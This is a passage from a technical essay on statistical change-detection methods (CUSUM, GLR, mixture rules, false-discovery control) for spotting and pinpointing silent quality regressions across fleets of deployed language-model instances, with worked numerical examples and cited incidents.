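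Monitoring each server separately would not have isolated the second change, because sessions with the bug could run on any server. The operator would have had to separate sessions that had been idle for an hour from the rest, and nobody had a reason to do that before finding the bug.

### Finding the right slice

The comparison between pooled and separate monitoring therefore assumes that the operator knows how to divide the instances, which is not the case at the start. In 2025, the useful division was by server pool for the first bug, by chip for the second, and by batch size and model configuration for the third.

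An imperfect division of traffic can still speed up detection. If a slice contains all the affected traffic and makes up a third of the total, the affected share within it is three times as high. The divergence per request is then nine times as large, while requests arrive a third as often, so detection takes about 900,000 requests overall instead of 2.7 million. But a division unrelated to the fault slows detection. Ten equal slices that each contain the same 0.8% of affected traffic would take several times as long to raise an alarm as the pooled monitor, because each collects only a tenth of the evidence. The operator should therefore keep the pooled monitor alongside the per-slice monitors.

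Trying several ways of grouping the same traffic requires few extra responses by comparison. With ten groupings, each monitor's false-alarm limit must be ten times as strict, which adds only 33 responses from the affected servers.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the main product metrics showed no obvious problem when users complained about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in the autumn of 2025. To find which users or machines were affected, the team trained models to predict hourly user retention from the software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription type, and ran evaluations on each kind of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and the team removed them. It also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware.

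The search found no single large fault. One bug, which made the model switch languages mid-answer, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If the same share of requests were affected and the failure rates were 5% and 15%, a pooled monitor would need at least 28 million requests to detect the bug.

When a release is announced, it is easier to know how to divide the traffic for monitoring. Engineers often send a new version a small part of the traffic first, a practice called canarying, so that a fault affects few users. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes an example service that fails on 20% of requests to the new version, which receives 5% of traffic. The overall error rate is only 1%, and the errors are barely visible on a graph of all traffic but obvious on a graph for each version.

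Routing may also depend on what a request contains. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that send suspicious cybersecurity requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but the portion could be large for a security researcher and zero for an auditor whose test prompts don't involve cybersecurity. The formula for random routing applies to either of them only if they use the share of their own kind of request that is rerouted.

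### Changes that end or overlap

The usual theory assumes that a change lasts until someone detects it, but the length limit lasted four days. Even if every response came from a changed instance, the running example's CUSUM, retuned for a rise from 5% to 8%, would need nearly nine days to detect that rise at 200 scored responses a day.

Average detection delay is a poor measure when a change may end before it is detected. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) proposes maximizing the probability of an alarm within a fixed time after the change begins, for a given limit on false alarms. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) shows that the best rule under such a criterion combines the likelihood ratios of only the most recent scores, over a period no longer than that fixed time. A simpler, related rule sums the last m log-likelihood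 ratios. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) compares this rule, among others, with CUSUM.

Choosing the period is difficult. After the failure rate rises to 15%, a window of 100 responses collects 7.0 units of evidence on average, but the running example requires 13.8. CUSUM avoids this choice, but its total returns to zero if a fault ends too soon to raise an alarm. If an instance fails on 15% of 150 responses and then recovers, the total typically rises to 10.5 and returns to zero after about 200 healthy responses. An operator who logs each day's highest total as well as the alarms would still have a record of the fault to compare with later complaints.

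Overlapping changes cause a different kind of error. Suppose engineers fix a bug that affects 10% of requests just as another bug begins to affect a different 10%. The pooled failure rate stays at 6%, as if the fix had failed. If both bugs are active at once, fixing one reduces the rate from 7% to 6%, which engineers could mistake for success. Google advises running only one canary at a time because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's signals. Operators can follow that advice for planned releases, but not for bugs they don't know about.

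### Faults that the score does not measure

Even on the right slice, a change cannot be detected from a score whose distribution stays the same, because the divergence is then zero. *CascadeRec* (2026) describes a recommendation system that uses language models to rerank lists of items. One model, Qwen3.5, initially failed on 97% of requests in a test with film recommendations. The system silently fell back to the original order of the list, so its quality scores matched those without reranking and did not reveal the failure. Engineers noticed only because they also logged how often the system could read the model's output.

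Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes may also have made errors harder to detect in 2025. If the model makes an error and corrects it, a coding task can still pass its tests, but the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens. A score for the final result would not show this, but the number of corrections or tool calls per task might.

In 2026 an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, tried scores of this kind on 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, InfoQ reports. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her audit, but the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified. Laurenzo had no access to the company's servers or routing logs. The session files recorded how Claude worked, which a score for the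 finished code would not have captured.

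## Detecting that some instance among many has changed

An operator who knows which instance gave each response can monitor every instance separately. Suppose the operator runs 200 instances, scores one response from each at every step, and for now asks only whether any instance has changed, not which one.

### One CUSUM per instance

The simplest rule runs a CUSUM on each stream and raises an alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. Two hundred healthy streams cause false alarms 200 times as often as one. To keep an average of a million steps between false alarms in the whole fleet, each CUSUM therefore needs an average run length of 200 million, and its threshold rises by ln 200 = 5.3. If one instance's failure rate rises to 15%, the delay is

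(13.8 + 5.3) / 0.070 ≈ 272 steps,

compared with 197 for a single stream. With exact thresholds, the delay rises from about 140 steps to about 215. The cost grows slowly: a fleet of 2,000 would add only another 33 steps.

The extra delay comes from counting false alarms per step. A million steps of this fleet contain 200 million scored responses. An operator who tolerates one false alarm per million responses, the same rate as for a single instance, can keep the threshold at 13.8 and the delay at 197. But the guarantee is then only 5,000 steps between false alarms, or 25 days at 200 steps a day.

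The thresholds need not be equal. Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, give stream k the threshold

ln γ − ln pₖ,

where the weights pₖ add up to 1, and prove that the average run length is at least γ. If the operator has just updated ten of the 200 instances, those ten could share half the weight. Detecting a change in one of them would take about 239 steps, and in one of the other 190 about 281.

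Thresholds can instead be chosen to make the delay equal for all instances, but this can make detection slower than necessary on some of them. Suppose a program checks some instances' answers, with a divergence of 0.070 per score, and an error-prone judge checks the others, with a divergence of 0.035. Equal delays then require a threshold twice as high for the instances checked by the program. Fellouris and Sokolov show that, when the required run length is large, such a rule takes about twice as long as necessary on those instances.

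### Sparse and dense changes

A change is sparse if it affects few streams and dense if it affects a large share of them. A faulty server typically causes a sparse change, with a large effect on one instance, while an update to a shared component, such as a retrieval system, may cause a dense change, with a small effect on every instance.

The table compares separate CUSUMs with a single CUSUM on the fleet's pooled scores. Both rules use log-likelihood ratios matched to the change in each row.

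| Change | Separate CUSUMs | Pooled CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, from 5% to 15% | 272 steps | 26,000 steps |
| All 200 instances, from 5% to 6% | about 7,500 steps | 70 steps |

Evidence from independent streams adds up. A rise from 5% to 6% has a divergence of only 0.00099 per score, but 200 such scores have a total divergence of 0.198 per step. Each separate CUSUM can use only the evidence from its own stream. The figure of 7,500 steps is the time until the first of the 200 CUSUMs reaches its threshold. When only one instance changes, pooling dilutes the evidence, as it does behind a shared endpoint.

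### Adding up the separate CUSUMs

Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed raising an alarm when the sum of the separate totals reaches a threshold:

W⁽¹⁾ₙ + W⁽²⁾ₙ + … + W⁽²⁰⁰⁾ₙ ≥ b.

The rule needs only one short update per instance. Because each CUSUM can't fall below zero, a healthy instance can't cancel the evidence from a changed one. Mei proved that the rule asymptotically minimizes the detection delay for every possible combination of affected streams.

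This result has little bearing on a fleet of 200 at a practical false-alarm rate. In the running example, a healthy instance's total averages about 0.66, so the sum over a healthy fleet averages about 130, with a standard deviation of about 14. A single changed instance adds 0.07 per step, so it takes 200 steps to add as much as one standard deviation of the noise from the rest.

The sum also doesn't account for a shared change starting at the same time on every instance it affects. Each CUSUM is calculated from the starting point that gives the strongest evidence of change in that instance, and on healthy instances that point is random.

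### Searching over sets of instances

Fellouris and Sokolov instead run a CUSUM for each set A of instances that might have changed together, and raise an alarm when

Wₙ(A) ≥ ln γ − ln p_A

for any set A. This is the GLR, with the affected set as the unknown parameter. They also study mixtures over the sets. For both, the extra delay compared with a rule that knows the affected set stays bounded as the average run length grows. The sum of CUSUMs lacks this property, called second-order optimality.

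Their simulation used five streams, two of which shifted by one standard deviation, with an average run length of 100,000 steps before a false alarm. A CUSUM with the two shifted streams specified in advance took 10.6 steps to detect the change, the GLR took 13.4 and the sum of CUSUMs took 15.3.

Two hundred instances have about 10⁶⁰ possible sets, far too many to track one by one. If the streams are independent and all sets have equal weight, however, the GLR statistic simplifies to

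max over s ≤ n of Σₖ max{0, Zₖ(s, n)},

where Zₖ(s, n) is the sum of instance k's log-likelihood ratios from score s to score n. For each starting point, the rule includes exactly those instances whose evidence is positive. Swapping the outer maximum and the sum gives Mei's rule.

The extra delay can be long even though it is bounded. Giving all sets of instances equal weight adds ln(2²⁰⁰) = 139 to the guaranteed threshold. Detecting a single instance with a 15% failure rate could then take about 2,170 steps, eight times as long as with separate CUSUMs. A lower threshold found by simulation would shorten the delay, but including sets that hardly ever change together would still add to it.

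An operator usually knows which sets of instances could plausibly have changed. Suppose the 200 instances run in 20 hardware pools of ten, and the operator gives a third of the weight to single instances, a third to whole pools and a third to the entire fleet. The rule then needs 221 running totals, one for each instance, one for each pool and one for the fleet.

| What changes | Candidates | Threshold | Delay | Delay if the set were known |
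|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance, from 5% to 15% | 200 | 20.2 | 288 | 197 |
| One pool, from 5% to 8% | 20 | 17.9 | 222 | 171 |
| The whole fleet, from 5% to 6% | 1 | 14.9 | 75 | 70 |

For a fleet with a known layout, this short list of CUSUMs is hard to improve on. It covers both rows of the earlier table with very little computation, and its false-alarm guarantee needs no simulation. It is less effective when a change follows none of the listed groupings, such as one that affects thirty instances scattered across the pools.

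### When any number of instances may change

Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, assume that a change affects each stream with probability p₀. Their rule also estimates the size of each stream's shift. If Gₖ(s, n) is the GLR evidence from stream k for a change that begins at score s, the rule raises an alarm when

max over s ≤ n of Σₖ ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ e^(Gₖ(s, n))) ≥ b.

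The logarithm suppresses weak evidence and keeps most of the strong evidence. With p₀ = 0.1, evidence of 1 counts as only 0.16, while evidence of 10 counts as 7.7. Small chance fluctuations in many streams therefore add little noise, but a few clearly changed streams can still cause an alarm.

The choice of p₀ matters less than one might expect, and in Xie and Siegmund's simulations, setting it too high did less harm than setting it too low. They also ran two versions in parallel on 400 streams, one with p₀ = 0.02 and the other with p₀ = 0.33. When one stream shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the pair took 17.8 steps to detect the change, compared with 23.3 for a single version with p₀ = 0.1. When 160 streams shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the pair took 12.3 steps, compared with 14.4 for the single version.

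*Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data*, by Chan (2015), derives a different transformation from the smallest change that anyone could detect. Let zₖ be stream k's sum of scores since the supposed change, measured in standard deviations. On a healthy fleet of N streams, the share with z above a level w is roughly e^(−w²/2), and chance moves this share by about

√(e^(−w²/2) / N) = e^(−w²/4) / √N.

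An excess of streams above w is detectable only if it is larger than this. Chan therefore scores each stream by its likelihood ratio against a change that just reaches this limit at every level:

g(z) = ln[1 + p₀(0.83 e^(z²/4) − 1)], with p₀ about 1/√N.

The rule adds these scores over all streams, counting negative values of z as zero, and takes the largest sum over the possible starting points. Chan proved that it achieves the smallest possible delay, to leading order, as the number of streams grows. The theory assumes normally distributed scores and shifts of a fixed size, and the delay depends on how many streams change:

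- With fewer than about ln γ affected streams, the delay is roughly proportional to ln γ divided by their number, as in the classical theory. For an average run length of one million, ln γ is about 14.
- With more than that, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the total number of streams.
- With more than about √(N ln γ), detection takes a single step in the limit.

The next table gives average delays from simulations by Xie and Siegmund and by Chan, with 100 streams and an average run length of about 5,000. Every affected stream shifts by one standard deviation, so the total signal grows from left to right.

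| Rule | 1 affected | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single GLR | 25.5 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Sum of CUSUMs | 53.2 | 23.0 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund, p₀ = 0.1 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Chan, p₀ = 0.1 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The sum of CUSUMs did badly when only one stream was affected, even though its log-likelihood ratios assumed the correct shift, which Xie and Siegmund's and Chan's rules were not given. The gap was much larger with 10,000 streams and one affected, where the sum took 246.5 steps to detect the change, compared with 37.7 for Chan's rule and 32.7 for the largest single GLR. Chan's rule was the best or nearly the best throughout.

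The normal distribution is a poor model for rare failures over short periods. In the running example, one failure on a single response gives z = 4.4. A normally distributed score gets that high about once in 150,000 times, but a healthy instance fails on one response in 20. An operator should therefore apply Chan's rule to failure counts over longer periods, or use the GLR for scores of 0 and 1 in Xie and Siegmund's formula.

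Another objection is the amount of computation required. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) calls Xie and Siegmund's rule infeasible for monitoring many streams over long periods, because it has to store past data and search over starting points. This matters for sensors that produce thousands of readings a second, but much less for language models, because checking a few hundred starting points for 200 instances takes far less computation than generating one response.

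Chen, Wang and Samworth, in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, avoid the search altogether. Their method, ocd, works as follows:

1. Run CUSUMs on each stream for a range of possible shifts, both upward and downward.
2. Each CUSUM's last reset suggests when a change may have begun. Add up every other stream's scores since that time and express each sum in standard deviations.
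3. Discard the sums below a cut-off, then add the squares of the rest.
4. Raise an alarm if this total, or any single CUSUM, reaches its threshold.

The full method uses a positive cut-off to detect sparse changes and a cut-off of zero to detect dense ones. The work per step does not grow with time. Chen, Wang and Samworth prove that a slight variant has at least the required average run length. Up to logarithmic factors, the variant's delay is at most proportional to s/ϑ² when s is below √N, and to √N/ϑ² for denser changes. Here N is the number of streams, s is the number that change, and ϑ² is the sum of the squared shifts. For 200 instances, √N is about 14.

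The window-limited CUSUM with James-Stein estimation suits dense changes. For normally distributed scores and a window of w steps, Halme and colleagues approximate its delay as

w + b / (I − M/2),

where I is the total divergence per step and M is the expected total squared error of the estimates. With 200 separate sample means, M is 200/w. If all the shifts are equal, pulling the estimates towards their common average reduces it to 3/w.

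When the whole fleet moves from 5% to 6%, I is about 0.2. With sample means, the statistic would drift upward only if the window were longer than 500 steps. With James-Stein estimation, a window of 30 steps gives a delay of roughly 120, compared with 70 if the operator knew the change in advance. In a simulation with 20 streams, the method beat the GLR only when about 40% or more of them changed.

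### The 100-stream comparison

In 2026, Halme and Koivunen compared six rules on 100 streams of normally distributed scores. The change came at step 100 and affected 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams. They scaled the shifts so that the total divergence was always 0.5 per step, which made a change in 100 streams no larger overall than a change in one. They set each threshold by simulation to give an average run length of about 1,000.

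| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Xie and Siegmund's mixture, Chan's rule, ocd | Fastest for very sparse changes; advantage shrinks as more streams change |
| Window-limited CUSUM with James-Stein estimation | Improves as more streams change, with large gains over the GLR for very dense changes |
| GLR, window-limited CUSUM with sample means | Delay depends little on how many streams change |

No rule was best for both kinds of change. Halme and Koivunen suggest running two window-limited CUSUMs side by side, one that uses James-Stein estimates and one that sets small estimates to zero. However, the theory of such combinations is still undeveloped.

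Two features of the simulation limit how well its results apply to a fleet of models. The shifts were random, with about three in ten of the affected streams moving in the opposite direction from the rest. An update that makes every instance slightly worse would cause more uniform shifts, which should favour James-Stein estimation further. The six rules also used no information about which streams were likely to change together. In an example by Xie and Siegmund with 625 sensors on a grid, a rule that used how the signal faded with distance detected the change in 25.6 steps, while their mixture rule took 78.3. An operator's record of which instances share hardware or tools would provide similar information.

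### Instances that change at different times

The GLR, Xie and Siegmund's mixture and Chan's main rule all use a single starting point for every instance, so during a staged rollout they combine evidence from recently updated instances with healthy scores from before their update. The sum of CUSUMs avoids this because each CUSUM has its own starting point.

Chan tested this with staggered changes. For shifts of half a standard deviation, the sum of CUSUMs and Chan's rule with p₀ = 0.3 both took 20.7 steps to detect the change. For shifts of 1.3 standard deviations, Chan's rule was still faster, taking 7.9 steps to the sum's 10.0. Applying a similar transformation to each CUSUM before adding them reduced the sum's delay for these larger shifts to about 9 steps. The transformed sum seems a sensible choice for an outside observer who can tell instances apart but doesn't know the rollout schedule.

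Separate CUSUMs are also a strong choice for detecting the first change as soon as possible. Fellouris and Sokolov cite proofs that this method is asymptotically optimal when every stream may change at a different time and delay is measured from the earliest change.

A provider with a rollout log can add up the log-likelihood ratios of all updated instances, counting each from its own switch, without having to search for starting points. Suppose it updates 20 instances a day, each instance gives 200 scores a day, and the update raises the failure rate from 5% to 6%. The first group contributes about 4.0 units of evidence on the first day. With a 1% lifetime limit on false alarms, the threshold is 4.6, so the alarm comes after about 216 steps, when only 40 of the 200 instances have the update. No single instance would have produced more than about 0.2 units by then.

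### Instances that share traffic

Scores from different instances may be correlated even if none has changed. Several instances may receive the same hard request at about the same time, or call a tool that is briefly unavailable. Adding up log-likelihood ratios as if the streams were independent then overstates the evidence.

Even a weak correlation matters in a large fleet. If any two of the 200 scores in a step have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of their sum is

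1 + 199 × 0.01 ≈ 3

times as large as for independent scores. A pooled CUSUM for a rise to 6%, with the textbook threshold of 13.8, would then cause a false alarm roughly every 2,000 steps, or ten days, instead of less than once in a million steps. Separate CUSUMs keep their guarantee, as long as the scores are independent from one step to the next. Fellouris and Sokolov's proof adds up weighted Shiryaev-Roberts statistics, and each of these still rises by 1 per step on average, however the streams are related.

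If the operator can estimate the correlations from healthy data, Halme and Koivunen recommend whitening the scores, which means transforming them into uncorrelated ones before applying a combining rule. For normally distributed scores with mean shifts μ and covariance matrix Σ, the divergence per step is

½ μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

If a change affects every instance equally, a correlation of 0.01 cuts this to a third of its former value, so the delay in detecting the rise to 6% grows from 70 steps to about 210. Adding more instances could not reduce the delay below about 140 steps, because a small rise in every instance looks much like a batch of harder requests.

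Correlation between instances' scores makes a single changed instance easier to detect, because the other instances' scores show how hard the current requests are. With a correlation of 0.5, the other scores would nearly double the information in each score. Whitening uses this information automatically by subtracting from each score the value predicted from the others.

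## Naming the changed instances and limiting wrong names

After an alarm from a fleet, an operator may claim that something has changed, that a particular instance has changed, or that no other instance has. Each claim needs different evidence.

A pooled CUSUM supports only the claim that something has changed. It uses only the fleet's total number of failures at each step, which would stay the same if the instances swapped scores. If the fleet's failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, all 200 instances may have moved to 6%, or 20 may have moved to 15% while the rest stayed at 5%.

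The operator needs evidence from an instance's own scores to name it as changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) base a proof on this point in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. Suppose twenty instances have changed and the operator wants to know whether instance 21 has too. If the streams are independent, the scores from the other 199 instances have the same distribution either way, so only instance 21's scores provide evidence. When the whole fleet moves to 6%, the pooled CUSUM raises an alarm after about 70 steps, but a separate CUSUM needs about 19,000 steps to show that a given instance has changed.

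To claim that no other instance has changed, the operator needs evidence that each of the others is healthy. Each score from a healthy instance gives 0.051 units of evidence against a rise to 15%. After a known update, the operator needs about ln(19,900)/0.051 ≈ 195 responses from each of 199 instances to rule out such a rise with at most a 1% chance of overlooking one. This does not rule out smaller rises.

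### Why one changed instance is usually easy to name

Suppose instance j has changed, instance i has not, and their scores are independent. At each step, the evidence that j changed rather than i is

ℓ(X_j) − ℓ(X_i).

The changed instance's log-likelihood ratio averages +0.070 and the healthy one's averages −0.051, so the difference grows by

0.070 + 0.051 = 0.121

per step. This is the sum of two KL divergences, that of the changed distribution from the baseline and that of the baseline from the changed distribution. Naming is faster than detecting because the healthy instance's good scores also count against it.

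If the operator knows when the change began, it takes about ln(100)/0.121 = 38 steps for the odds to favour the changed instance over one given unchanged instance by 100 to 1. Picking it out from 199 unchanged instances takes longer, because a few of them will look changed by chance. Their likelihood ratios average 1 each, so the sum averages 199. The changed instance therefore needs a likelihood ratio of about 99 × 199 for the operator to be 99% certain, which takes 141 steps. Separate CUSUMs take about 272 steps to detect the change, since they must limit false alarms over a million steps.

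The simplest way to name an instance is to pick the one whose CUSUM first reaches the threshold. Warner and Fellouris (2023), in *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum*, study this rule for K independent streams of which exactly one changes. They prove that, if no false alarm has come before the change, the probability of a wrong name is at most about

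(K − 1)(1 + 1/I) × b e^(−b),

whenever the change happens. With 200 instances and a threshold of 19.1, this is 0.03%. A rough count gives the same answer: 199 healthy CUSUMs, each with an average run length of at least 200 million, have 272 steps in which to reach the threshold first. With the lower threshold of 13.8, which allows a false alarm every 5,000 steps, the bound rises to about 4%.

The rule needs a likelihood ratio for each stream, which an operator may not have for high-dimensional data such as embeddings of responses. Chen, Moushegian and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals*, replace it with a difference of Hyvärinen scores. For a density q, this score is

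½‖∇ ln q(x)‖² + Δ ln q(x),

where ∇ is the gradient and Δ the sum of the second derivatives. It doesn't depend on the constant that makes q integrate to 1, which is often the hardest part to compute, and a neural network can learn it from data. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on wrong names, and the error rates in their simulation stayed below it. But the operator must still model the data after the change as well as before, and the method needs continuous data, so it doesn't apply to scores of 0 and 1.

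### When the alarm points to the wrong instance

The figure of 0.121 assumes that the rival stays healthy and that its scores are independent of the changed instance's. If an update makes one agent pass bad results to another, and the second agent's failure rate also rises to 15%, the expected difference in evidence is 0.070 − 0.070 = 0, and further scoring will not show which agent caused the problem. If ten instances fail because they share a faulty search tool, the operator may correctly name one of them and roll it back without fixing anything. Naming a server would likewise not have identified the cause of the idle-session bug in Claude Code.

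An alarm can also come too early to identify the changed instance. If users complain 20 steps after the change, the changed instance will typically have failed three times, but about three of the 199 healthy instances will have failed at least four times.

When several instances change, the possible answers overlap. Warner and Fellouris simulated three streams, two of which changed, with a separate CUSUM for each possible set of changed streams. The CUSUM for only one of the two changed streams also grew, though more slowly than the correct one, so the most common wrong answer named just one of them. The CUSUM for one changed and one unchanged stream had no drift, so it took a long time to return to zero. For a wrong set whose CUSUM has no drift, the proven bound on wrong names shrinks only in proportion to 1/b instead of exponentially. There is still no exact theory for several simultaneous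 changes, even if the operator knows how many streams will change.

The operator may also want to know what kind of change has occurred. Suppose a broken tool would raise an instance's failure rate to 15% and a bad prompt would raise it to 13%. The divergence between these two possibilities is only 0.0017 per response, about one fortieth of the divergence from the baseline. The operator would therefore need many more responses to identify the fault than to detect that the instance had changed.

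### Detecting and identifying with one rule

Tartakovsky and colleagues review a criterion for both detection and identification that Igor Nikiforov proposed in 1995. It requires an average of at least γ scores before a false alarm or a false identification, and the best procedure is the one that meets this requirement with the shortest worst-case delay. For large γ, that delay is roughly ln γ divided by the smallest relevant divergence, either from the baseline or from another possible change. For one changed instance among independent ones, the smallest divergence is 0.070, and limiting false identifications does not increase the leading term of the delay. For the tool and the prompt, the smallest divergence is about 0.0017, and the delay is over 8,000 responses.

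It is rarely necessary to make wrong names as rare as false alarms. Nikiforov's later criterion, from 2000, instead limits the probability β of a wrong name, given that no false alarm came before the change. The delay is then roughly the larger of

ln γ / (divergence from the baseline) and ln(1/β) / (divergence from the nearest rival).

With β = 1%, telling the tool from the prompt takes about 2,700 responses.

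Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 2000 and restricted Nikiforov's rule to a window of recent scores. The window must be long enough to detect a change but short enough to exclude most data from before the change, and the theory doesn't determine its exact length. In 2021 Alexander Tartakovsky also allowed dependent data within each stream, but assumed that the streams are independent of each other, that only one can change, and that the distribution of the change point is known.

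Oskiper and Poor's matrix CUSUM, from 2002, needs no window. It compares every candidate with every other candidate as well as with the baseline. Warner and Fellouris (2022), in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum*, modify it to discard old data automatically. Let ℓᵢ(n) be the log-likelihood ratio of candidate i against the baseline at step n. Their rule keeps the ordinary CUSUM total Yᵢ for each candidate and, for each rival j, a second total:

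Vᵢⱼ(n) = max{0, Vᵢⱼ(n−1) + ℓᵢ(n) − ℓⱼ(n)}, reset to 0 whenever Yᵢ(n) = 0.

The operator names candidate i when Yᵢ reaches a threshold b and Vᵢⱼ reaches a threshold h for every rival j. With K candidates, the average run length is at least e^b/K. A computer can easily update the roughly 40,000 totals needed for 200 single instances, but it could not cover every possible set of instances.

### Why late changes cause wrong names

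The original matrix CUSUM does not reset Vᵢⱼ when Yᵢ returns to zero. It can therefore fail badly if a change comes late, because data from before the change can fit one possible change better than another. Suppose an instance's failure rate might rise to either 8% or 15%. Responses from the healthy instance fit 8% better, so each adds 0.044 on average to the total for 8% against 15%. After 10,000 healthy responses, this total is about 440.

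If the rate then rises to 15%, the total falls by 0.027 per response and takes about 16,000 responses to return to zero. The CUSUM for 8% against the baseline reaches 13.8 after about 320 responses. If both thresholds are 13.8, the operator wrongly names the rise to 8%, because the evidence for 15% over 8% would need about 510 responses to reach the threshold even if it started from zero. The error lasts longer if the instance was healthy for longer before the change.

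Resetting the comparison whenever the CUSUM for 8% is at zero removes nearly all the healthy data. Warner and Fellouris prove that, with this reset, a high enough threshold h keeps the probability of a wrong name below any chosen level for changes within any period fixed in advance. They conjecture that a single threshold works for all change points. This is difficult to prove because the error probability is conditional on no earlier alarm, which becomes rarer as time passes.

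The simulations used two streams of normally distributed scores, an average run length of only 100, and changes occurring no later than step 50. When both streams could change at once, the original matrix CUSUM's worst error probability was close to 1. The adaptive version and the rule of naming the first CUSUM to cross its threshold both stayed near 0.2 or below. When only one stream could change, the three methods became almost indistinguishable as the permitted delay increased. Separate CUSUMs are therefore probably enough for naming one faulty server.

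### When instances change separately

Over a year, many instances may change at different times and for different reasons. Requiring a minimum average run length for each stream roughly limits the number of false alarms, but not the proportion of alarms that are false. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of

(healthy instances named) / (all instances named),

which counts as zero if the operator names none. If ten names include one healthy instance, the proportion is 10%.

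A limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) at each fixed time can be misleading when the timing of the report depends on the data. If no instance has changed, every name is wrong, so a report made at the first alarm has an FDR of 100%. Any rule with a finite average run length will eventually produce such a report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated a rule that limits the FDR to 5% at each fixed time. On 100 unchanged streams, it produced a false report within 400 steps in 91% of runs.

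### Thresholds on posterior probabilities

If the operator knows how often changes occur, they can use Shiryaev's formula to calculate the probability p that each instance has changed. Halme and Koivunen explain that naming every instance with p of at least 95% keeps the FDR at or below 5%, averaged over the assumed distribution of change points. The operator can also name as many instances as possible while keeping the average of 1 − p across the named instances below 5%. For example, they could name three instances with probabilities of 99.9%, 98% and 90%, because the average of 1 − p is about 4%.

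*Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (Chen and Li, 2019) gives a rule for limiting the proportion of changed streams among those still in use. At each step, the rule keeps the largest set of streams whose average probability of having changed is below the limit and permanently withdraws the rest. If all streams have the same distributions and the same constant chance of changing at each step, no other rule that meets the limit gets more use out of the streams on average at any time.

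Limiting the average probability of change is less suitable for a fleet in which one bad instance can do serious harm than for a pool of exam questions, some of which may leak. Suppose one instance has a 90% probability of having changed and the other 199 have 0.1% each. The average is 0.55%, which is below a limit of 1%, so the operator would leave the suspect instance running.

*Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures* (Lu, Chen and Li, 2022) allows other limits, including one on the probability that any changed instance is still running. This probability is above 90% while the suspect is in service. Withdrawing the suspect reduces it only to 18%, because each of the other 199 instances has a small chance of having changed, and these chances add up. A limit of 1% would force the operator to withdraw most of the healthy instances.

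All these methods depend on the assumed frequency of changes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested one of Lu and colleagues' rules, assuming that half the streams would change, after an average of about 100 steps. When changes followed that pattern, the rule was fast and kept its FDR below 5%. When nothing changed, its first report was wrong in 95% of runs.

### Error over patience

An operator without a reliable estimate of how often changes occur could demand an FDR of at most 5% regardless of when the changes occur or when the report is made. That implies a 5% lifetime limit on false alarms, which makes later changes slower to detect. If the possible change points are given weights of 1/[ν(ν + 1)], detecting a change at step ν requires an extra ln[ν(ν + 1)] of evidence.

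Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. Their criterion, error over patience, is the largest value of

(FDR when the operator reports) / (expected time until the report)

over all change points and all stopping times. The expected number of wrong names can replace the FDR. If the ratio is at most α, a report within H steps has an error of at most αH.

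Running a separate Shiryaev-Roberts rule or CUSUM on each of K instances, with a common threshold of K/α, limits the expected number of wrong names to α times the number of steps. With 200 instances and α equal to one in a million, the threshold is 200 million, or 19.1 on the natural log scale, the same as for an average of a million steps between false alarms. The expected number of wrong names in any 90-day period of 18,000 steps is then at most 0.018. The limit holds even if the streams depend on one another, provided that each likelihood ratio averages at most 1 on a healthy instance, given the past of the whole fleet.

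| Rise to 15% begins at | Delay, FDR of at most 5% at any time | Delay, error over patience of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 128 steps | 272 steps |
| Step 5,000 (25 days) | 361 steps | 272 steps |
| Step 1,000,000 (almost 14 years) | 511 steps | 272 steps |

When several instances have changed, the operator can use a lower threshold and still limit the FDR. The e-d-BH method ranks the instances by their Shiryaev-Roberts statistics and names the top r, where r is the largest number for which all r statistics reach K/(αr). If twenty instances change, the threshold can fall to a twentieth of its usual value, which shortens the delay from 272 steps to about 229. The lower threshold also raises the risk of an occasional wrong name. The FDR limit allows this because one healthy instance named alongside twenty changed ones makes up less than 5% of the named instances.

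In simulations with 100 streams, 50 of which shifted by half a standard deviation, e-d-BH took 77 steps to identify 80% of the changed streams, compared with 112 for a common fixed threshold. But its first report included only about two of the 50, so an operator who stops looking after that report would miss almost all the changed instances.

### Rolling back now or waiting

Suppose an operator knows that exactly one of 200 instances updated at noon now fails on 15% of responses, but doesn't know which. The changed instance produces one extra failure per step, which costs $1. Rolling back a healthy instance costs $1,000, including the cost of the delay before the operator finds the changed one.

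At first, every instance is equally likely to be the changed one, so the probability that a given instance has changed is its likelihood ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for the whole fleet. The table assumes that evidence from the changed instance accumulates at the average rate and that the other 199 likelihood ratios add up to 199.

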